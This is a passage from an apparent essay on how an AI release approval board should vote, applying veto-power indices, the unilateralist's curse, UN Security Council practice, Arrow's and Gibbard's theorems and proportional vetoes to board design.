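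The old procedure of voting in sequence distorted a minority of votes. Economists who analysed more than 10,000 votes by committee members estimated that about half the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of the votes cast in sequence simply followed earlier ones. Those votes can still decide a close result, and they make a lopsided one look more conclusive than it is.

Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou compared the two procedures using 17 years of records, with transcripts of more than 500 meetings. They examined the discussions, the votes and the quality of the decisions, and their results favour simultaneous voting, according to Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*. Simultaneous voting may affect the discussion because a member who cannot wait to see how respected colleagues vote has more reason to question them beforehand.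 But the comparison is largely between earlier and later years, and the FDA was also under pressure over its experts' conflicts of interest when the procedure changed, so the procedure may not explain all of the difference.

Simultaneous voting does not remove the influence of whoever speaks first. David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee studied one FDA panel's divided votes on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. According to RAPS (2013), a society of regulatory professionals, they found that members assigned to speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. Early speakers may have set the terms of the discussion, leaving members with other concerns isolated by the time they spoke.

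Some have asked whether the FDA's committees should vote at all, since the agency might learn more from a good discussion than from a tally. In a survey that BioPharma Dive describes, 95% of 400 current and former committee members wanted to keep the votes. The consultancy that ran the survey has clients who appear before the committees, so it has an interest in the result. The Federation of American Scientists also wants to keep the votes, and recommends that the FDA's guidance rule out voting in sequence. A board that gives or withholds consent has to vote, so it can choose only how to vote.

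### Procedures for the board

The charter can require each member to file written findings before any discussion, and keep them sealed until all five are in. A member would state what she examined, what she found and how strongly it points either way, and attach the logs. She would state separately how much risk she is willing to accept, so that her colleagues can tell a bad test result from a high κ. Sealing the findings keeps the first speaker from shaping everyone else's account of the evidence. The written record also makes it risky to invent results. It is harder to stop members from leaving results out, so the form should ask for any that count against the member's own position. The company should register each test with the board before running it and report the result whatever it is, which would bring the company closer to the commitment in Akkar's model.

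After the discussion, members should vote simultaneously and then give their reasons. Drawing lots for the speaking order would at least prevent the same person from always having the advantage of going first. Whether the ballots should also be secret is a separate question, which depends on the danger of bribery and pressure.

To prevent free-riding, the board should name an investigator for each important question, such as whether the safeguards withstand a determined attacker, and give her the time, money and access to answer it. When five people share responsibility for reading the logs, each can hope that someone else has done it, but a named investigator has to sign the answer. The member who is hardest to satisfy could choose the questions, so that the company has to meet her standard of proof even though she cannot block the release alone. An investigator may be biased, and a board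 that relies only on her report will adopt her errors. A colleague with different leanings should therefore have the same access and the right to repeat any test on which the decision depends.

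## Who should hold a veto and how to limit it

A member who is hard to satisfy may want the power to stop a release on her own, as well as the right to choose what investigators look into. Suppose the board still needs three approvals, but one of them must be the security official's. If all five members share an aim, and each independently approves 80% of good releases and 25% of bad ones as before, her veto changes the results as follows.

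| Rule | Good releases approved | Bad releases approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvals | 94.2% | 10.4% |
| Three approvals, including the security official's | 77.8% | 6.5% |
| Four approvals | 73.7% | 1.6% |

The veto rejects 16 more good releases in every hundred than the plain three-approval rule, and stops only four more bad ones. Whatever the value of κ, one of the other two rules has a lower loss, because the veto gives extra weight to the errors of a member who judges no better than her colleagues.

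If she were a much better judge, approving 95% of good releases and only 5% of bad ones, her veto would beat both other rules for any κ between about 0.9 and 18. But few boards have enough settled cases to show that one member is that much better, and if her colleagues do know it, they can defer to her without giving her a veto.

A better reason for a veto is that a decision could harm one party in a way the others cannot compensate. Suppose four members would each gain one unit from a release and the fifth would lose ten. Under majority rule, the four could approve it despite a net loss of six. If the fifth member would lose only two, a veto could block a release that benefits the group overall, but the others could each pay that member a little over half a unit to agree. Where no payment is possible, as with deaths or a breach of national security, a veto makes sense if the holder's loss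 is usually larger than everyone else's combined gain. ITER's host has this kind of claim to a veto over safety.

The other good reason to grant a veto is that an essential party would not join without one. This reason rests on bargaining power, so the designer should ask whether the party would really stay out and whether the board would be worth having without it.

On the board of five, the investors' director has no good claim to a veto, since money can make up for a financial loss. The executive hardly needs one, because the company can always decline to release its own model. The security official has the strongest claim, although most of the people an attack would harm are citizens she represents, and the public-interest member may represent them too.

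### Measuring the power of a veto

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, proposed a way to measure how much power a voting rule gives each member before anyone knows what the votes will be about. In their method, members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order, and the pivotal member is the one who gives the proposal enough support to pass. A member's power is the share of all possible orders in which she is pivotal.

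Five members can arrive in 120 orders, and each member takes each position in 24 of them. The security official is pivotal if she arrives third, fourth or fifth, because at least two colleagues have already arrived and only her approval is missing. That happens in 72 orders, so she has 0.6 of the power. The executive is pivotal only if he arrives third and she has arrived before him. She comes before him in half of the 24 orders in which he is third, so he is pivotal in 12 orders and has 0.1 of the power. The same is true of each of the other three members.

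Without the veto, each member would have a share of 0.2. Enlarging the board barely reduces the veto holder's share, which would still be 0.56 on a board of nine that needs five approvals. Requiring four approvals on the board of five reduces it to 0.4, because any two of her colleagues could then block a release as well.

The index is based only on the voting rule, not on what members want. If the security official is always the last to be persuaded, every release that her colleagues support depends on her vote.

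### Several vetoes and the unilateralist's curse

Once one member has a veto, others will ask for one. Suppose all five members get one, and each wrongly blocks 5% of good releases, independently of the others. The chance that all five let a good release through is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the board blocks 22.6% of good releases.

Each extra veto holder stops far fewer additional bad releases than the one before, but blocks almost as many additional good ones. Suppose each holder independently misses 5% of bad releases and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. Adding a second holder stops 4.75 more of every hundred bad releases and blocks 4.75 more of every hundred good ones. Adding a third stops only 0.24 more bad releases and blocks another 4.5 good ones.

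The same arithmetic applies when anyone may go ahead alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want the common good and can each take some step without the others' consent. Each estimates the value of the step, with an error that follows a bell curve. If p is the chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful step is beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is

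1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose five companies hold similar models, and publishing one would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the errors in their estimates of its effect. Each company then has a 16% chance of wrongly expecting a benefit, so there is a 58% chance that at least one publishes. If publishing would instead do that much good and each company could veto it, there is a 58% chance that at least one would.

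Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people who can each decide an outcome alone share their information, defer to a majority vote or allow for the possibility that their own judgment is the outlier. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if she estimates the benefit at more than one standard deviation. By the same reasoning, each of four veto holders should block only if she estimates the harm at more than one standard deviation. As under unanimity, her vote matters only if everyone else approves, and their approval is evidence that she may be wrong.

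One objection is that lone actors have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Lone refusers are even harder to assess, because nobody sees what a blocked release would have done.

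### How vetoes entrench the status quo

Vetoes can also cause deadlock when nobody is mistaken. Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players or their aims differ more.

Suppose the board chooses how widely to offer the model, on a scale from 0 (nobody) to 10 (everyone). The security official's ideal is 3, the safety researcher's 4, the public-interest member's 6, the investors' director's 8 and the executive's 9, and each prefers the level closest to their own ideal. If access is now at 5, majority rule moves it to 6. If the security official has a veto, it stays at 5, because she blocks any increase and only two members want a decrease.

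| Who has a veto | Levels of access the board cannot change |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 |
| Security official | 3 to 6 |
| Security official and executive | 3 to 9 |

Giving the other three members vetoes as well would not lengthen the last range, since their ideals lie between 3 and 9. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such veto players "absorbed". But he assumes that veto players know what they want, and extra holders who can misread the evidence still add their own errors.

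Tsebelis's example of the reverse process is the European Union, whose governments moved from unanimity towards qualified majorities after the Single European Act came into force in 1987. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The governments had also just committed themselves to that market, so the new voting rule was probably not the only cause.

Tsebelis argues that whether stability is good or bad depends on the status quo. He adds that if a political system cannot change its policies, judges or officials may make the rules themselves. Similarly, if a release board is deadlocked, the company may look for a way around it.

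### The UN Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and a decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes. It fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it, but they can abstain without blocking it. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains that the major powers would not have joined the UN without a veto, and that enforcement might have involved their own troops. The UN also gave fewer members a veto than the League of Nations, where any member of the council could block action.

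One of the ten elected members is pivotal only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, so this happens in 84 × 8! × 6! of the 15! possible orders, or about 0.19% (8! means 8 × 7 × … × 1). The elected members together therefore have 1.9% of the power. Each permanent member has 19.6%, about 105 times as much as an elected one. The calculation treats an abstention as a refusal, so it somewhat overstates the permanent members' power. Before 1965, when the Council had six elected members and needed seven votes, their combined share was 1.3%, according to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*. Adding four seats barely raised that share and reduced each elected member's power.

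By April 2026 the permanent members of the UN Security Council had cast 320 vetoes against 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 156, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18. The permanent members justified the veto by the risk to their own forces, but 60 of the vetoes, 51 of them Soviet, kept countries out of the UN. Members now use the veto largely to protect allies. The United States has used it most often to protect Israel, and Russia has blocked 18 drafts on Syria since 2011. Vetoes have also become more frequent, with 36 between 1990 and 2014 and 47 in the next ten years. These counts leave out drafts that nobody put to a vote because a veto seemed certain.

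A veto favours whatever happens if the board makes no decision, which may not be the status quo. In September 2026 Russia and China, arguing that the sanctions on Iran had already lapsed, blocked another year's mandate for the experts who monitor them, although 11 members voted for it (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026)). In October Russia vetoed an American draft that would have backed Morocco's claim to Western Sahara and ended the peacekeeping mission there. Russia's own draft to extend the mission got only three votes, so the mission's mandate was due to expire the next day (Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). If a release board's approvals expire after a year, one member could similarly shut down a system that hospitals rely on by vetoing its renewal. The charter could prevent this by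 limiting the veto to first releases.

Members can also block a body without a formal veto. The National reported that the Council's committee on Iran had no chair more than nine months into 2026, because members could not agree on who should lead such committees.

Attempts to restrain the UN Security Council veto have mostly won over states that don't use it. In 2012 five small countries proposed that permanent members explain their vetoes and not use them to block action against genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. They withdrew the proposal after the permanent members strongly opposed it. Two voluntary pledges of restraint over mass atrocities followed in 2015. France backs both and the United Kingdom backs one, but neither country has cast a veto since 1989. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every veto since then, back neither pledge.

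In 2022 the General Assembly, where all UN members sit, decided to meet within ten working days of any veto unless it was already holding an emergency session on the subject. It met about the Iran veto on 1 October 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Permanent members don't have to defend their vetoes at these meetings, but Security Council Report found that all of them had done so. They still blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. The wars in Gaza and Ukraine gave them more occasions to use the veto, so publicity may have some effect, but any effect must be small.

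The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each block the abolition of their veto, because all five must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter. The designer of an approval board should therefore set the limits of a veto before granting it, and should not let the holder veto changes to those limits.

### A proposed veto over uses of AI

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that universities, research funders and the websites that distribute models set up bodies that can block harmful uses of AI research. Grounds for a veto would include autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance of political opponents or ethnic minorities, and breaches of international humanitarian or human rights law. The bodies could block transfer and deployment, but not research or publication. However, one of the paper's sample grant conditions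 doesn't respect that limit, because it requires a committee to review work on autonomous systems before publication.

The proposed bodies have eight to ten members with equal votes, including researchers, ethicists, a lawyer and two or three people chosen by affected communities. In the example charter, five of eight members must agree to block a use. A similar body would have thirty days to decide on military funding, which would be permitted if the body missed the deadline. Researchers could appeal, and the body would revisit each veto every year.

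Sahoo and colleagues say that affected communities should hold veto authority. The example charter gives the body a veto over the university, but the communities hold only two of its eight seats, so they need three other members to join them to block anything. A charter could protect them by requiring their consent for a narrow class of uses, such as surveillance aimed at them.

One objection to the proposal is that governments would capture the committees and suppress inconvenient research. According to the proposal, narrow grounds for a veto, mixed membership, appeals and publicity reduce this risk, and the alternative is unchecked military use. But some safeguards, such as conditions in contracts, need no veto. A second objection is that reviews would slow research, though according to the proposal they would take only 30 to 60 days. The third concerns who gave the committees their authority.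 The proposal's answer is elections, fixed terms and public meetings.

The evidence that such vetoes would work is thin. The proposal's mathematical model assumes that vetoes are fully enforced, so it cannot show that they would be. Among the proposal's precedents, medical review boards can stop research, but nuclear inspectors can only report violations. Those reports may go to the Security Council, where a permanent member can block action against itself or an ally, as the proposal acknowledges.

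### Limiting a veto

Every limit that makes a veto harder to abuse also makes it less useful in some case where the holder is right.

| Limit | Abuse it prevents | Protection it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Named grounds only | Blocking a release to win a concession on something else | Against dangers that nobody listed |
| Delay only | Blocking a release for ever | Against harms that more time won't reduce |
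| Written reasons | Blocking without an argument that others can check | Against dangers known only from secret evidence |
| Override by a larger majority | Holding out against everyone else | For a member who alone would bear the harm |
| Expiry | Keeping a veto after the reason for it has gone | For a party that joined because it had one |
| Two members needed | Blocking through one member's error or self-interest | Against dangers that only one member sees |

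Limiting a veto to grounds named in the charter works only if someone other than the veto holder decides whether those grounds apply. If the majority decides, it can overrule her. An outside arbiter could instead rule within a week on whether her objection fits the charter, without judging whether it is right.

A veto that only delays should be available once per release, or the holder can use it repeatedly to prolong the delay. Sometimes a veto only delays a decision because the same decision can be reached another way. Tsebelis recounts that when President Mitterrand of France refused to sign decrees from a government led by his opponents, the government passed the same measures through parliament as laws. Even a month's delay can give the holder considerable bargaining power if the company has announced a launch date.

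A veto holder can almost always find a respectable reason for a veto. Bostrom and colleagues note that the United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution against Israeli settlements by saying that the resolution would impede peace talks. A reason is more useful if colleagues can test it, as they could test a claim that a particular attack defeats the safeguards. If the evidence is secret, the security official could show it to colleagues with clearance.

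In the United States, two-thirds of both houses of Congress can override the president's veto. If the security official's four colleagues could unanimously override hers, her share of the power would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. With the error rates used at the start of this section, the board would approve 86.0% of good releases instead of 77.8%, and 6.8% of bad ones instead of 6.5%. That is a very good trade if the members' errors are independent, but a poor one if the other four all relied on the company's report and she alone found the flaw.

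On the board of five, letting any two members block a release is the same as requiring four approvals. The charter could instead name three members and let any two of them block. If each independently objects to 5% of good releases, they would together block 0.7% of them, compared with 14.3% if each could block alone. But if each notices the danger in only half of bad releases, requiring two objections lowers the share they stop from 87.5% to 50%. An outsider who controlled one of the three would still need a second to block a release.

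The board can set an expiry date for a single veto, as in the yearly review that Sahoo and colleagues propose, or for the veto power itself. If only single vetoes expire, opponents can wait and try again, so the board should also ask what has changed since the veto. The power could lapse after three years unless four of the five members vote to renew it. The other four members could then keep or end it without the holder's consent.

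The right limits depend on why the member has a veto. If she has it because she is a better judge, a veto that delays the decision, requires written reasons and can be overridden gives her time to persuade the others. If she represents people who would suffer irreparable harm, letting those who gain override her would defeat the veto's purpose, so restricting it to narrow grounds is a better limit. If she would not join without a veto, the designer can impose only limits she will accept, and has the best chance of getting her agreement before she joins.

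## Voting on several options and on the findings behind a verdict

A board can usually do more than approve or refuse. The board of five might release its model to everyone, release it only to hospitals and vetted security firms, or refuse. A third option makes a voting rule much harder to design, because every option may lose to another. The result can then depend on who sets the order of the votes.

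### Majority cycles

Suppose the members rank the options as follows.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive, investors' director | Full | Limited | Refuse |
| Public-interest member, safety researcher | Limited | Refuse | Full |
| Security official | Refuse | Full | Limited |

The security official ranks the limited release last because she expects one of the chosen firms to leak the model, which would help attackers while most defenders still had no access.

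Three members prefer a full release to a limited one, four prefer a limited release to refusal, and three prefer refusal to a full release. Whichever option the board picks, at least three of the five members would prefer the same alternative. Condorcet also described such majority cycles in 1785. If each member were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, independently of the others, a cycle would occur in 540 of the 7,776 possible combinations, or about 7%. Real rankings are not random, so the figure for an actual board could be higher or lower.

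If the board votes on two options at a time, a chair who knows these rankings can get any result she likes by holding her favourite back until the board has voted on the other two. If the first vote is between full and limited release, full release wins and then loses to refusal. If the first vote is between limited release and refusal, limited release wins and then loses to full release. The chair keeps this power even if members look ahead, but she needs a different order. With refusal held back, they would see that full release would lose the second vote, so they would treat the first vote as a choice between limited release and refusal, and limited release would win.

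### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings avoids this problem. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, applies when there are at least three options. No method can then meet all of these conditions:

- it works for every possible combination of members' rankings;
- it always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle;
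- it ranks one option above another whenever every member does;
- no member is a dictator, whose every preference becomes the group's;
- the collective order of any two options depends only on how members rank those two.

Majority voting on pairs breaks the second condition, as the cycle shows. Another common method, the Borda count, breaks the last condition. If each member gives two points to her first choice and one to her second, limited release scores 6, full release 5 and refusal 4. If the executive and the investors' director then both move refusal above limited release, full release leads limited release by 5 to 4, even though no member has changed how she ranks those two options.

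Boards can still decide sensibly despite Arrow's theorem. Majority rule meets all the conditions when there are only two options, and a board usually needs one decision, not a complete ranking. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that work on a narrower range of rankings, or that use more information than rankings contain. But Allan Gibbard showed that the veto returns if a designer keeps the other conditions and only lets the collective ranking be inconsistent about ties. The result is an oligarchy, whose members can impose whatever they all want. Each of them can also stop the group from ranking any option above one she prefers.

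The second theorem concerns dishonest ballots. It applies to any rule that always picks one winner without using chance, lets at least three options win, and allows members to hold any ranking. Under such a rule, either one member dictates the result or a member can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. Gibbard's version covers every kind of ballot, so replacing rankings with scores does not help. A rule that uses chance can avoid both outcomes, but if it is strategy-proof and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, it amounts to drawing one member's name and doing what she wants.

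The theorem does not establish how often or how easily members can manipulate a rule. Under the Borda count, the executive could try to replace limited release with full release by ranking limited release last. If only he does this, all three options tie on 5 points, and he wins if he has the casting vote. But if the investors' director does the same, refusal wins with 6 points, the worst result for both. Slinko and White (2008) study this risk of overshooting in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* They prove that under any non-dictatorial rule that allows each of three or more options to win, a voter sometimes has a strategic vote that avoids this risk, whatever voters with similar preferences do. A member still has to know roughly how her colleagues will vote, so sealed simultaneous ballots make manipulation harder.

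### Options on one scale

In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting never cycles when an odd number of voters see the options as points on one scale, and each voter likes options less the further they lie on either side of a favourite point. The median voter's favourite then beats every other option. This is why the board's access settled at 6 in the earlier example of a scale from 0 to 10.

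With three options, the rankings fit a single scale if at least one option is nobody's last choice, since that option can go in the middle. On the board of five, every option is somebody's last choice. If the company could convince the security official that the chosen firms would have no copy of the model to leak, she might move limited release up to second place. Limited release would then beat full release by three votes to two and refusal by four to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to a single scale, even when they still disagree about which point on it is best.

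On a single scale the median is also strategy-proof, which is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because members can no longer hold every possible ranking. A designer can make the rule more cautious by adding fixed ballots from "phantom" voters, and Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that this gives nobody a reason to lie. If the charter adds two phantoms who always choose 0, the median of the seven ballots is the favourite of the second most cautious real member. Access would then be 4 instead of 6, the same result as requiring four approvals out of five for each increase.

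Black's result fails when the board decides on two independent things, such as how widely to offer the model and how strict its safeguards should be. Suppose each member keeps their earlier ideal level of access, also has an ideal level of safeguards on a similar scale, and prefers the package closest to that ideal pair when both levels are plotted on a chart.

| Member | Breadth of access | Strictness of safeguards |
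|---|---|---|
| Security official | 3 | 10 |
| Safety researcher | 4 | 5 |
| Public-interest member | 6 | 7 |
| Investors' director | 8 | 1 |
| Executive | 9 | 4 |

The median is 6 for access and 5 for safeguards. The first three members in the table prefer access of 5 and safeguards of 6, so this package wins by three votes to two. The last three would then vote to raise access back to 6. Finally, the executive, the investors' director and the safety researcher would vote to lower safeguards back to 5. The board is back where it began, although a majority supported every step.

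Voting once on access and once on safeguards avoids the cycle and gives the median position on each. It also prevents members from trading one against the other, even when a majority would gain from the trade. A lasting decision is usually worth that loss, provided that members can judge each matter by itself. If the right level of access depends on how strict the safeguards are, the board should settle the safeguards first.

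### The power to write the proposal

The median result also assumes that members can propose any option, but often a company writes one proposal and the board can only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal studied this situation for public budgets in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes one figure to the voters, and if they reject it, spending falls to a level fixed by law. The worse that level is for the voters, the more spending the official can get them to accept.

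Suppose only the executive can make a proposal about access, and it needs three approvals. His ideal is 9. The investors' director will vote with him, so he needs the public-interest member, whose ideal is 6. She accepts any proposal at least as close to 6 as the default is.

| Access if the proposal fails | Most she will accept | Access the executive gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
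| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

The executive does best when a failed vote means no access, although he likes that outcome less than anyone. A cautious agenda-setter benefits in the same way from a reckless default. If a failed vote meant access for everyone, the security official could propose her ideal of 3 and win with the votes of the safety researcher and the public-interest member.

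This is a problem for the default of holding a model back. That default is often the safer choice when members may be wrong, but it gives the most power to a company that controls the proposals. Requiring four approvals helps only a little, because the executive would then have to satisfy the safety researcher but could still get an access level of 8. A better remedy is to keep the default and let any two members propose an amendment. Two members could then propose a level of 6, which beats every other level.

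Evidence from Oregon supports the theory. School districts there needed voters' approval for budgets above a legal limit, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916. The limit was often very low, so voters who rejected a budget risked drastic cuts. From 1987 to 1990, a new rule let districts keep at least the previous year's spending after a defeat. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, two of whom invented the model, report in *The twilight of the setter?* that the rule sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative.

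Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, but further proposals make the agenda-setter even stronger when options vary in several ways. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. In settings such as the choice of access and safeguards, she ends with her favourite outcome whatever the default was, even though the voters foresee what she will do and she cannot make binding promises about later proposals. A real chair would have less control, because the model assumes perfectly calculating voters. The result is still a good reason to share the right to propose and to limit how many times a board can revise one decision in a meeting.

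### A proportional veto for groups

Majority voting can also leave a large minority with the option it likes least. An individual veto would protect its members, at the cost of deadlock. In 1981 Moulin proposed giving each group a power to exclude options that grows with its size. To find out whether a group can block an option:

1. work out what share of all the voters belong to the group;
2. count the options that everyone in the group prefers to the one in question, as a share of all options;
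3. add the two shares, and if they come to more than 100%, the group blocks the option.

On the board of five, two members can block an option they both rank last of three, because their share of the board (40%) and the share of options they prefer to it (67%) total 107%, which is more than 100%. One member cannot, since 20% plus 67% is 87%. Four members can block an option if they all prefer the same alternative, because 80% plus 33% is 113%, but three members with only one such alternative cannot, since their total is 93%.

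In the cycle above, the executive and the investors' director block refusal, while the public-interest member and the safety researcher block full release. Only the security official ranks limited release last, so it survives. Moulin proved that at least one option always survives.

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, analyse a family of rules that give minorities more or less protection. Each member gives one point to each of her k favourite options and then has k vetoes. Members take turns, and each veto removes a point from the member's lowest-ranked option still available. If that option has no points left, it drops out and her veto falls on her next-lowest option. With k = 2 and the members voting in the order of the first table, the cycle resolves as follows.

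| Stage | Full | Limited | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| After each member's first veto | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After each member's second veto | Out | 0, the winner | Out |

With k = 1, full and limited release would tie. In general, a higher k protects smaller groups. An option cannot win if more than 1/k of the members rank it last, and when k equals the number of options, the possible winners are exactly the options that pass Moulin's test.

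The drawback is that the winner may suit the membership as a whole less well. Kizilkaya and Kempe treat members and options as points, with greater distance meaning greater dislike. With three options, the winner's total distance from all members can, in the worst case, be three times that of the best option if k = 1, and five times if k is 2 or 3. With more options, the worst-case ratio keeps growing with k.

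Members may find it easier to mark the options they accept than to rank them all. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, warn against turning such ballots into rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily. In their example, three voters each approve two of four options, and the conversion leads to the choice of the only option that none of them approves.

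They look instead at voters' flexibility, the share s of the options that each voter approves. If a group of flexible voters is large enough, at least one of them should approve the winner. Choosing the option with the most approvals guarantees this only for groups larger than 1 ÷ (1 + s) of the voters. The best possible rule, which gives more weight to flexible voters, lowers that threshold to 1 − s. Suppose two members of a five-member board accept either refusal or a limited release, and the other three accept only a full release. Counting approvals gives a full release by three to two. Under the best rule, the threshold is a third of the board, which the two flexible members exceed, so at least one of them must approve the winner. This rewards willingness to compromise, but a member could gain the extra weight by approving an option that she knows cannot win.

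A board that gives groups a veto also needs to require a minimum level of support. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) used existing data to test rules for deciding which of several options a society should consent to at all. In one set of 319 cases, people ranked four AI-written answers to ethical questions. In 50 of those cases, a majority threshold alone accepted an answer that a minority should have been able to block. In 52, a proportional veto alone accepted an answer that fewer than half the people approved. Their preferred rule avoids both failures by making an option easier to block when fewer people approve it. But they assume that people vote honestly, which a release board cannot assume.

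The proportional veto is risky for the main decision of a release board because it treats refusal as an option like any other, so two members who dislike refusal can rule it out. If the other three rank refusal first and full release last, the board approves a limited release that a majority opposes.

The veto also depends on how the company divides up the options. Suppose the executive replaces full release in the cycle with four versions that differ only in their launch dates, making six options in total, and all members rank the dates in the same order. The executive, the investors' director and the security official all prefer the four full releases to the limited one. They can block the limited release because they make up 60% of the members and the four full releases make up 67% of the options, for a total of 127%, which exceeds 100%. The executive and the investors' director can still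 veto refusal. Only the full release with the most popular date survives.

A proportional veto is better suited to the details of a release the board has already agreed to make. The members might have to choose ten binding conditions from a list of thirty. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, extend Moulin's principle to such packages, so that no group has to accept a disproportionate number of conditions it opposes. One way to do this is to choose a single condition by proportional veto, remove it from the list and repeat until ten are chosen.

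### When the findings contradict the verdict

A verdict often rests on several findings. Suppose the charter allows a release only if the safeguards resist misuse and the model stays within its authority, meaning it does only what its user has allowed. The members judge the evidence as follows.

| Member | Safeguards hold | Stays within authority | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
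| Public-interest member | Yes | No | No |
| Security official | Yes | No | No |
| Safety researcher | No | Yes | No |
| Investors' director | No | Yes | No |
| Board | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | No, 1–4 |

If the board votes on each finding, both pass and the charter requires a release, but if it votes on the verdict, the release fails by four votes to one. The two results conflict even though no member has reasoned badly.

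In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) explain that this puzzle, the discursive dilemma, is one case of an impossibility theorem they proved in 2002. The theorem applies to groups of two or more people who judge at least two findings and whether both are true. No procedure for combining their judgments can meet four conditions at once: accept every consistent set of individual judgments, always produce a complete and consistent set of collective ones, treat all members alike, and use the same rule to decide each question from the votes on that question alone.

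The last condition is the easiest to give up. A board can vote only on the findings and derive the verdict from them, or vote only on the verdict and issue no collective findings. List (2002) proves in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting also avoids the dilemma if members can be lined up so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The member in the middle then determines the board's position, as in Black's result. Members who differ only in how much evidence they demand would often line up this way, but those in the table cannot.

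### Voting on findings or on the verdict

Suppose each member judges each finding correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the board decides by simple majority.

| What is true of the model | Approved by votes on findings | Approved by a vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both requirements met | 88.8% | 74.9% |
| One requirement met | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Neither met | 0.3% | 0.1% |

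A board approves many more good models when it votes on the findings instead of the verdict, because errors on different findings don't accumulate. A member who wrongly doubts one of two sound findings votes wrongly on the verdict, but casts one correct vote if the board votes on each finding separately. If every bad model fails exactly one requirement, voting on findings gives the lower loss whenever κ is below about 6.

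When false approvals are more harmful than that, the board can require more votes for each finding. If it required four votes on each, it would approve 54% of good models and 0.5% of models with one fault, which is better than either majority method once κ is above about 7.7. This rule also prevents the dilemma when there are only two findings. If both pass, at most one member doubts each, so at least three members accept both.

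This protection disappears as the list of findings grows. With five findings, each of five members might doubt a different one. Every finding would then pass by four votes to one, and the board would release a model that all five want to refuse. A charter should therefore list few findings, or also require a majority vote on the verdict itself.

A direct vote on the verdict is harder to manipulate than a vote on the findings. In a direct vote, a member who opposes the release can do no better than vote no. When the board votes on findings, the public-interest member in the example can foresee that both findings will pass and that the board will approve a release she opposes. If she falsely denies that the safeguards hold, that finding fails by three votes to two and the board refuses the release. Any of the four opponents could do the same by rejecting the finding they accept. Whoever drafts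 the findings also has some of the power of an agenda-setter, because splitting one finding into two or merging two into one can change the result.

Voting on findings is better for accountability than voting on the verdict, with one serious exception. The company can learn from the findings what to repair, and outsiders can compare them with what happens after the release. If the board votes on the verdict and refuses, the company may have no fault to correct, since a majority in the example is satisfied on each point. The exception is that if the board releases the model based on its findings, four of its five members can truthfully say they thought it should not be released.

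The choice between the two methods therefore depends on what the members disagree about. If they share an aim but differ over evidence, they should vote on findings, with a written standard for each. If they value outcomes differently, they should vote openly on the options, because voting on a finding such as "the benefits outweigh the risks" amounts to voting on the verdict without saying so. Many boards face both kinds of disagreement and need both kinds of vote. They could have one group make the findings and another choose among the options, as OpenAI does when one group assesses a model and another decides. If members may be hiding their aims, voting on findings gives a dishonest member more to manipulate, but it also requires her to make claims that colleagues can check against the logs.

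### A ballot for three options

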